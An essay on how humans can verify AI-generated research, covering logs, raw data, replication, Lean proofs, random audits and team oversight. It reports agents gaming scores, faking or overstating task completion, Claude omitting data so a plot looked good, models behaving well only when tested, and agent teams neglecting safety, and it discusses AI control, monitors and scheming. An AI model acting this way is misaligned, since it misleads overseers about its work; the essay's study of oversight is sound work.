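An agent that does computational research works by writing code and running commands, so its developers can log every step automatically, whereas nobody records everything that happens at a laboratory bench. Access to logs and code raised the accuracy of Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's AI auditor from chance level to about 75% of projects.

This advantage is smaller when an agent directs physical experiments, because a log can record the agent's instructions but not what happened in the test tube. It also shrinks as output grows. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The winning method for a given fault was the best of roughly 150. People couldn't inspect nearly that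 many by rerunning them, so another AI model read the code and rejected any method that differed materially from its written description. People therefore had to trust an AI model to read most of the record, even though the record was complete.

Supervisors also need evidence about whoever produced the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A manager's code review might catch innocent bugs but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still useful if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Journals rely on the same kind of trust in authors. Carlsmith points out that evidence that nothing is being hidden may be harder to get for an AI system, so reading the same report would justify less confidence if an AI wrote it.

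On the other hand, supervisors can test an AI system in ways they can't test a scientist. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had Agent Laboratory plan the same study 1,000 times and found that it tended to pick the first four benchmarks on the list. It still did so in another 1,000 runs when they didn't tell it the best previous scores. A scientist would remember the earlier attempts, and a reader of any one paper would see nothing odd about the choice.

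Carlsmith expects a great deal from tests like these, but warns that they fail if a model deliberately behaves well only during tests. Jan Leike of Anthropic reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. Afterwards the model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, which suggests that its good behaviour did not depend mainly on recognising tests.

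### Training can reward the appearance of success

A person who fabricates a figure usually has to decide to do it, but an AI agent may do something similar because of how its developers trained it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes agents that skip the difficult parts of a task, produce a long list of what they have done, and barely mention what is missing. A commenter discussing the piece on the forum LessWrong summarises a classic explanation. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the grader can't tell real success from apparent success, training rewards both equally, and apparent success takes less work.

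Suppose that an honest attempt earns approval with probability p, and that the grader catches a faked success with probability d. Faking earns approval more often than honest work does if

1 − d > p.

If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and the grader catches half of the fakes, faking succeeds more often, at 50%. Faking becomes more attractive when tasks are harder, because honest attempts succeed less often, and when results are harder to check, because the grader catches fewer fakes. On an impossible task, honest attempts never succeed, so faking has better odds unless the grader catches every fake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

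The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a case that closely resembles a fabricated figure. While writing a theoretical physics paper with Claude, he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude left one out on the grounds that it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve, and the result "looked great". Earlier, Claude had also changed parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

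Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval also removes the errors that graders notice, so the rest are mostly errors that people tend to miss. A forger who discards every unconvincing blot likewise sends journals the fakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model. Journal reviewers were better at spotting problems in manuscripts like those they had seen before, so experience with human errors may be poor preparation for catching such mistakes.

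AI agents often confess, which is one advantage they have over human fraudsters. Greenblatt found that when asked whether it had completed all its instructions, Claude typically admitted at once that it had not. A commenter from an AI company, who thinks current models are fairly well aligned, makes the same point and adds that they don't strategically cover up their mistakes. But a supervisor has to think to ask, and Greenblatt also found that agents continuing a project often didn't mention earlier cheating, partly because the write-up had misled them too.

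Greenblatt's account comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, so it can't show how common these problems are. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that they would be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

### When faults are common

People who check AI research will probably meet faults much more often than journal reviewers, who may go years without receiving a manuscript that contains a duplicated image. Only six of CodeScientist's 19 findings survived both outside review and an inspection of the code. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, detected cheating in only 2.4% of cases, which they excluded. But cheating is a much narrower category than error, and the agents had to get past a monitor that read their code. The base rate of faults evidently depends on the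 agent, the task and what counts as a fault.

If faults are common, the low-prevalence effect should mostly disappear, since radiologists missed far fewer cancers when half the mammograms showed cancer. The difficulty then is how much there is to check. The auditor with logs and code flagged 78% of faulty projects and 30% of sound ones. If those rates held, the auditor would produce these results for 1,000 projects.

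| Faulty projects | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged projects that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 297 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% | 3% |
| 500 | 390 | 150 | 72% | 24% |

If ten projects are faulty, almost every flag is a false alarm, but an unflagged project is very likely to be sound. If 500 are faulty, most flags are correct, but a supervisor can no longer assume that an unflagged project is sound, and has 540 flags to investigate. The American Society for Microbiology needed 1.5 hours for each figure concern. At that rate, the 540 flags would take about 20 weeks of full-time work, and a concern about a whole project would probably take longer than one about a figure.

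Faults may not stay common. Greenblatt expects developers to fix the most noticeable ones first, since those also annoy paying customers. Supervisors would then be looking for faults that are rarer and harder to spot, and people search badly under those conditions.

### Many copies, the same mistakes

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, some as researchers and some as reviewers. This would solve the shortage of reviewers if the copies made different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their mistakes are independent, five reviewers together would miss only about 0.2% of faults (0.3⁵). But if every copy is blind to the same 20% of faults, they will miss at least that 20%, however many copies review the work.

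Different models also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without an answer key nobody would know which one to believe.

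Studies disagree about whether using models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make substantially more similar errors, as do more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers, and found about as much correlation between models from different developers as between models from the same one. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, or models from different developers may have become more alike as they improved. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

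Human reviewers share blind spots too, as the *BMJ*'s planted errors showed, so this difference is one of degree. Greenblatt identifies a further weakness of AI reviewers. Another AI's write-up can convince them that the AI achieved something it didn't, occasionally even when their instructions name the exact kind of cheating to look for. Without such instructions, they miss cheating much more often.

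AI models also have no career to lose, whereas a scientist who fabricates data risks dismissal and disgrace. This difference is easy to overrate, because Rossner saw no decline in image manipulation after the *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening, and paper mills have little reputation to protect. Developers can also retrain a model and so change every copy at once, which no university can do with its staff. Leike reports that Anthropic added training data against one kind of harmful behaviour by agents, and that from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour fell to essentially zero in the company's tests. But the company already knew how to measure that behaviour, and a fault that nobody has noticed remains in every copy.

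### How soon can supervisors correct mistakes?

Journals can take years to retract a faulty paper, but supervisors can repeat a computational study in hours, and often cheaply. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

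(trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible strong model − weak teacher).

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at about $22 per agent per hour of research.

The company then tested how far this success extended. The agents' best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it notes that it tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method. Even so, the company learned the limits of an impressive result before publishing it, which journals and their readers often fail to do.

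Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these attempts. Repeating the experiment would not have exposed them, because the same trick would have worked again. Rerunning CodeScientist's experiment would also not have revealed that the agent never used the graph it built. Repetition mainly guards against lucky results, so someone still has to check whether the experiment measured the right thing.

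Correction may come too late when people act on a result immediately. Carlsmith notes that a developer can try again if flawed research leads to a failed training run, but may have no second chance if it supports the decision to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects itself, but point out that this takes time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and abandoned it only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

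### Can people judge automated alignment research?

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so AI agents could help enormously. The dispute is about whether people could tell if the agents' work was right.

Carlsmith's answer depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Some resembles ordinary science, with experiments, competing explanations and new predictions. The rest is conceptual, such as an argument about how a future system might behave, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work because people have a good record of judging science. Agents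 could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

Leike is more optimistic. He thinks people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and trustworthy enough to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) for them. Human researchers could understand its work because alignment is their own field. They could also measure much of its progress and have agents replicate the most interesting results many times. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

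In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth thinks that if a company relies on an early AI system to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, the most likely failure is a solution that looks fine but is wrong. The company can't safely test the solution, because that would mean building a superintelligence. It could ask the AI to criticise its own solution, but finding an argument that satisfies the company's researchers is much easier than solving the problem. This can happen even if the AI intends no harm, so evidence that it isn't scheming would not help.

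Wentworth was criticizing AI control, research on limiting the damage a scheming AI could do. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that Wentworth had described its main limitations reasonably well, but that stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research still deserved a substantial share of the effort. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had really argued the central question of how likely scheming is, or how hard it is to fix, compared with other problems. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) finds Wentworth's account plausible but concludes, more hopefully, that people who want more capable AI and people who want safer AI may share an interest in fixing poor but plausible work.

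That common interest may not extend to the hardest cases. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI research and development is "pretty verifiable" because agents can repeatedly try things and improve on various metrics. Companies could therefore automate the work that makes AI more powerful before they can trust AI to do conceptual work on safety.

Bowkis and colleagues add that individually sound papers can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose that a supervisor initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, and that after reading them the supervisor still sees a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the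 papers show nothing. The probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about 50 times as high.

In a comment on Leike's essay, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, also doubts that people can isolate the difficult judgements and check them, because an agent makes such judgements whenever it decides what to plot or which pattern to mention. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much, and that for some time people will still evaluate the important results and can correct shared errors through their instructions. But he agreed that getting better judgement out of the models is one of the plan's biggest weak points.

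Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer to Bowkis and colleagues. They chose problems where benchmarks, rather than fallible people, are used to judge whether a method works. For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven faults on which experienced researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method also beat the best human idea. That comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates how well the winner performs. More importantly, Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

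The record of peer review supports Carlsmith and Leike where a checker has something definite to compare the paper with, such as a registered outcome or the code behind a result, but it weakens the case for relying on expert readers. Science's good record comes from many groups repeating and building on one another's work over years, while individual reviewers miss most of the serious errors in a paper. A human-level AI researcher could write papers that experts fully understand and still wrongly approve.

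The record also complicates the common argument that checking work is easier than producing it. Checking a formal proof can be much easier than finding one, but a supervisor checking an experiment has to detect a convincing false report, which may take far less effort to produce than a true one. Experienced researchers could not tell AI-altered blots and tumour images from real ones, and each alteration took much less work than the experiment it misrepresented.

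Journals' experience with fabricated figures offers little direct evidence about conceptual research, where Wentworth's argument is strongest. People could count the fabrications because someone eventually found a matching image, the original data or a contradiction. No comparable count exists for persuasive but mistaken arguments about systems that nobody has built.

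## Which checks do not depend on a reader noticing?

People have usually exposed fabricated figures by comparing them with something else, such as another paper or the original data. Journals can make these comparisons routine, so they no longer depend on a reader becoming suspicious. For nine months from June 2023, the medical journal *Anaesthesia* set out to request the patient-level data behind every randomised trial it sent to reviewers. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that authors supplied the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). For six trials (9%), authors also told the journal about mistakes in their manuscripts, although the editors had asked only for data and code.

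Authors resisted Miyakawa's requests far more, probably because the requests went only to those whose results already looked too good. Of the 19 manuscripts Miyakawa rejected after resubmission, seven came with raw data that didn't match the results, and nine came with only some of the data or none. Both journals asked before acceptance, when authors had a strong reason to cooperate.

### What raw data can show

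Some fabrications are visible only in the raw data. Several reviews of ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, concluded that it reduced deaths from COVID-19. According to *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, the spreadsheet for one of the trials behind that conclusion contained repeating blocks of data. A reader who saw only the averages could not have found them. When reviewers excluded the trials that appeared to be fabricated, the evidence no longer showed a clear benefit.

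*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an earlier audit at *Anaesthesia*, in which editors examined patient-level data from 153 trials. They found false data in 44% and judged that 26% contained fabricated data. These rates would overstate the problem if the editors had mostly requested data from trials they already doubted.

Some tests need only the published numbers. One, called GRIM, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 25 people each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so 3.48 is possible but 3.47 is not. GRIM will not catch a fabricator who invents a complete set of scores and averages them correctly.

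Collecting data achieves little if nobody examines them. Bramley judged that more than half of the submissions included enough material to reproduce the results, but he did not have the resources to try. A journal or AI developer that requires raw data also has to pay someone, or run software, to compare the data with the report.

### Forged records

Raw data can be forged too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* describes a survey in which 250 scientists tried to distinguish real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right only 40% to 51% of the time. It also reports that an AI model would write code to alter diffraction data and battery measurements within minutes.

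A whole provenance record is harder to forge than a single picture because its parts have to agree with one another. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, researchers gave three AI models summary statistics about patients with hip fractures and asked for matching individual records. The average age was 85.6 in the real data and between 85.6 and 85.8 in the artificial data, but the relationships between variables differed substantially. The models were not being used to deceive anyone and had only summaries to work from, so a determined forger might do better.

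Careless forgers can expose more problems by handing over their raw data. *An extra pair of eyes* describes a pharmacology paper whose authors supplied raw data after questions about duplicated and edited images. The data had the same problems and more, and the journal retracted the paper.

Luo and colleagues propose that journals require uncropped original images and check each file's metadata, such as the time a camera recorded. They would flag files with missing metadata. Missing metadata is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove forgery, because ordinary software often strips it.

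A record is more trustworthy if the person or agent it describes can't edit it. Supervisors of AI agents can arrange this by having separate software keep the log and store a digital fingerprint of each file when the agent creates it. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to a file, but not whether the file was false from the start. A complete log would still show that an agent generated a dataset its paper describes as an existing benchmark, if a person or program checks for this.

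### Running the analysis again

With data and code, a checker can test whether the reported numbers follow from the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried this for a sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018. They could get the authors' data for only 146 papers (24.3%). For another 37, they found the original sources and could try to rebuild the dataset. They completed the check for 145 papers.

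| Material available | Results reproduced at least approximately | Results reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 88% | 75% |
| Authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources | 38% | 11% |

"Approximately" meant that every number was within 15% of the published one and p-values differed by no more than 0.05. Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so having the code may not explain the whole difference between the rows. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, a failure could also be their own mistake. Overall, the analysts confirmed the results of only about 104 of the 600 papers (17%), mainly because they could not get the data for most of the rest.

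Serious errors can be invisible in a published paper. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Duke University reported patterns of gene activity that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for a patient, and clinical trials began. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* recounts how the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes could not work out the analysis from the publications, so they reconstructed it from the raw data. They found that the rows of a spreadsheet had probably shifted by one, attaching measurements to the wrong genes. They also found that the labels for patients who responded to treatment and those who did not were reversed. The trials eventually stopped, and journals retracted several of the papers.

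Re-running an analysis does not test whether the data are genuine. An invented spreadsheet will give the same answer every time.

### Repeating the experiment

Replication tests the same claim with new data, so a fabricator can't prepare the result in advance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026). The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the new ones.

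It is often unclear whether a replication has succeeded. The new study might find a much smaller effect in the same direction, or one too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compared 13 ways of judging replication, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for the same body of work.

Suppose that half of the claims in a field are true, and that a replication succeeds 80% of the time for a true claim and 5% of the time for a false one. After one success, the probability that the claim is true is

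(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.05)] ≈ 94%.

After one failure, it is

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.95)] ≈ 17%.

A single failed replication is therefore good evidence against a claim, though about one in six claims that fail once would still be true. It is much weaker evidence of fabrication, because honest studies also produce false results by chance. The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells held up when other scientists repeated them, but this does not show that most of the originals were fraudulent.

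### Plans written in advance

Preregistration means recording the main question, measurements and analysis before seeing the results. Anyone can then compare the final report with the plan. The COMPare project did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 (86%) reported outcomes that differed from the plan, according to Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* notes that the trials added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without disclosing the change. All these reports had passed peer review, so the plans exposed selective reporting only when someone systematically compared the reports with them.

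A registered plan gives no evidence that the experiment took place. A dishonest author can register a sensible plan and invent data to fit it. Some could run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards.

Supervisors of AI agents can prevent late registration by withholding the test data until the agent has submitted its plan. This would also stop an agent from choosing the version of an experiment with the best test score, as AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory appeared to do. But an agent can write plans with almost no effort, so it could register hundreds and report only the one that worked. The supervisor would need to count every plan, including those that never led to a paper.

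### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a much stronger check. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves the points of the space linearly. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

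Expert readers had struggled with the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that in January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days someone found a gap, and Cowen and Gallardo withdrew the paper. Claude's counterexample shows that nobody could have closed that gap.

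Anthropic also published the new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Lean version proves every step and uses only the three standard axioms. Two external checking programs accepted the main theorems, which guards against a bug in Lean.

A person still has to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the intended one. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine has compared the formal statement with the paper's, and lists small differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild by a little-known auditing group, which expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians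 had known counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces since the 1980s.

The group also ran the proof through three checking programs. To test whether the proof would fail when it should, the group removed the word "closed" from the problem, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the proof. An auditor of experimental research can likewise plant a known fault and see whether the check finds it.

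The Lean proof and the written proof can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty argument that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The written argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the check did not show that the written argument was right.

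Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the bound requires four extra derivatives in the written version and five in the Lean version. They accept that the Lean version proves the main theorem, but want referees to examine the written proof as usual. Their request is reasonable if other mathematicians plan to reuse the proof's lemmas, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem.

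A proof checker can also check far more than any reader could. Anthropic describes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude produced, which contains 29,511 theorems and runs to about 13 million lines. Two external programs accepted it. To trust the result, a mathematician needs to understand the statement and the definitions it uses, but doesn't need to read the whole proof.

A computer cannot check a laboratory experiment the way it checks a proof. It has all the axioms and logic that a theorem's truth depends on, whereas a western blot depends on what somebody put into a gel on a particular day. Software can compare the printed figure with the raw image and recalculate the graph beside it, but no file can prove that the sample in lane three came from the treated mice. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment, which brings back all the uncertainty of replication.

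Most AI research is also experimental. A Lean proof could show that a program computes what its specification requires, but not that a training method will make a model honest in situations nobody has tested.

### Random audits

Supervisors who can't examine every report closely can examine a few at random. An auditor checks the data, code and logs, reruns whatever analyses they allow, and interviews the researchers or questions the agent. If supervisors choose the reports after the work is finished, nobody can prepare only the ones that will be audited.

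Suppose that supervisors audit 5% of reports and that an audit finds the fault in 80% of the faulty reports it covers. Each faulty report then has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of being caught. For a producer of n faulty reports, the chance of being caught at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ.

This is about 34% for 10 faulty reports and 87% for 50. The formula assumes that the outcomes for different reports are independent. They might not be, because one producer may make the same kind of mistake every time. If audits always recognise the faults of four producers in five and never recognise those of the fifth, the average detection rate is still 80%, but the chance becomes

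0.80 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

It can never exceed 80%, however many faulty reports a producer writes.

| Faulty reports from one producer | Caught at least once, independent outcomes | Caught at least once, one producer in five undetectable | Average number found | Average number found if one catch leads to an audit of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 34% | 32% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
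| 50 | 87% | 74% | 2 | 35 |

The last two columns, which are calculated for independent outcomes, show why supervisors need to follow up when an audit finds a faulty report. Random audits alone would find an average of two of the 50 faulty reports, leaving 48 in use. If supervisors also audited the producer's other work after the first discovery, they would find about 35.

When an AI model produces the research, its "other work" includes everything that other copies of the model have done. The model is easy to catch because thousands of copies can quickly write 50 faulty reports. But re-examining all their work could be a huge task, so supervisors could start with reports that used the same data, code or method as the one that failed.

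Barnett and colleagues simulated audits of 100 imaginary laboratories. Laboratories that put less effort into each study published more, and prolific laboratories were more likely to found new ones that inherited their habits. Without audits, standards collapsed in 99.8% of simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of simulations. They estimated that auditing at this rate would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

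Most of the benefit in the simulation came from an assumption that audited laboratories and their close relatives would automatically work more carefully afterwards. Real scientists may not react that way. Some authors found their own mistakes after *Anaesthesia* requested their data, which suggests that some scientists do, but Rossner saw no such effect from image screening. An AI model won't become more careful because another copy failed an audit, unless its developers use the result to change it. If they train the model to pass audits, it may learn to avoid only the faults that auditors find.

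Academic laboratories have little experience with real audits. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* (Kurreck, Castaños-Vélez and colleagues, 2020) describes several kinds tried in a Berlin neurology department with about 100 staff and students. Colleagues compared laboratory work with written procedures and checked how groups archived their data, and scientists from another institution reviewed some of the methods. Professional certifiers, who had no training in this kind of research, had missed problems specific to it. The study showed that such audits are practical, but it did not show how much fabrication they would catch, because they were voluntary and their subjects agreed to the schedule beforehand.

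### Why several checks may be no better than one

Suppose that three checks each miss 40% of faulty reports. If their misses are independent, all three will miss

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

If they all miss the same reports, they will together miss 40%, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. If 20% of faulty reports are undetectable by any of the three, and each check independently misses a quarter of the others, each still misses 40% overall. Together they miss

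0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³ ≈ 21%.

Comparing a report with its raw data, rerunning its code and comparing it with a registered plan each use different evidence, so these three checks are less likely to all fail on the same report than three AI reviewers reading the same PDF.

Even these checks can fail together. If someone invents a dataset, then writes code that analyses it correctly and a plan that matches, the report will pass all three. To catch this, supervisors need evidence that the author did not supply, such as a replication by somebody else or a log from software outside the author's control. A supervisor can estimate how often the checks miss the same faults by planting faults of several kinds and recording which checks find each one. Multiplying the checks' separate miss rates instead will usually underestimate how often a fault gets past all of them.

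### Debate, decomposition and critique

Many AI reports will still contain questions that only judgement can settle. Scalable oversight methods try to make those questions easier for a person to answer.

When two AI systems debate a claim, the honest side can ideally point to a single weak step for the judge to check. Suppose one system argues that a blot shows more protein after treatment, and the other replies that the control band came from a different gel. A judge with the raw images can open one file and see which system is right. Without the images, the judge has only two confident assertions and may believe whichever is better written. The case for debate is still mostly theoretical, so it is a poor reason to stop collecting raw data.

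Decomposition divides a hard question, such as whether a paper is right, into easier ones. A supervisor might ask whether the code loads the dataset named in the text, whether the number in the table matches the log, and whether the agent ran other versions. The beginners who used COBPeer did well on questions like these. But a paper can be flawed even if each part looks fine, and a supervisor can miss this if nobody asks how the parts fit together.

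AI-written critiques list possible faults for a supervisor to confirm, and confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. The supervisor still spends some time on false alarms, even when the AI has read the logs and code. Critiques are most useful when they cite a line of code or a file that the supervisor can open.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents check one another when they divide up a job, comparing single Claude agents with teams of nine. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents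 had to catch at least 27 cases to meet the first goal. That would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so they could not meet both goals.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Teams usually sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A supervisor can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or its results on one task.

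Srinivasan and colleagues then had agents review one another's work. They tested dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager as reviewers, with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat partly helped two models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable overall.

Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement also had a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Even this arrangement only partly closed the gap on the news task for Claude Opus 4.6.

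The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to about four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This analysis can't prove cause and effect, and the Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

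The agents were building software, not reviewing research, so applying the result to research oversight is an inference. It does fit the way journals work, where a reviewer may assume the image staff will check the figures, the staff may assume the reviewer has checked the argument, and neither compares the conclusion with the raw data. A supervisor of AI research could assign one person or agent to follow each important claim from the data to the conclusion, with authority to stop its release. In these experiments, the safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team, so appointing such a lead would not help with faults that the model can't detect.
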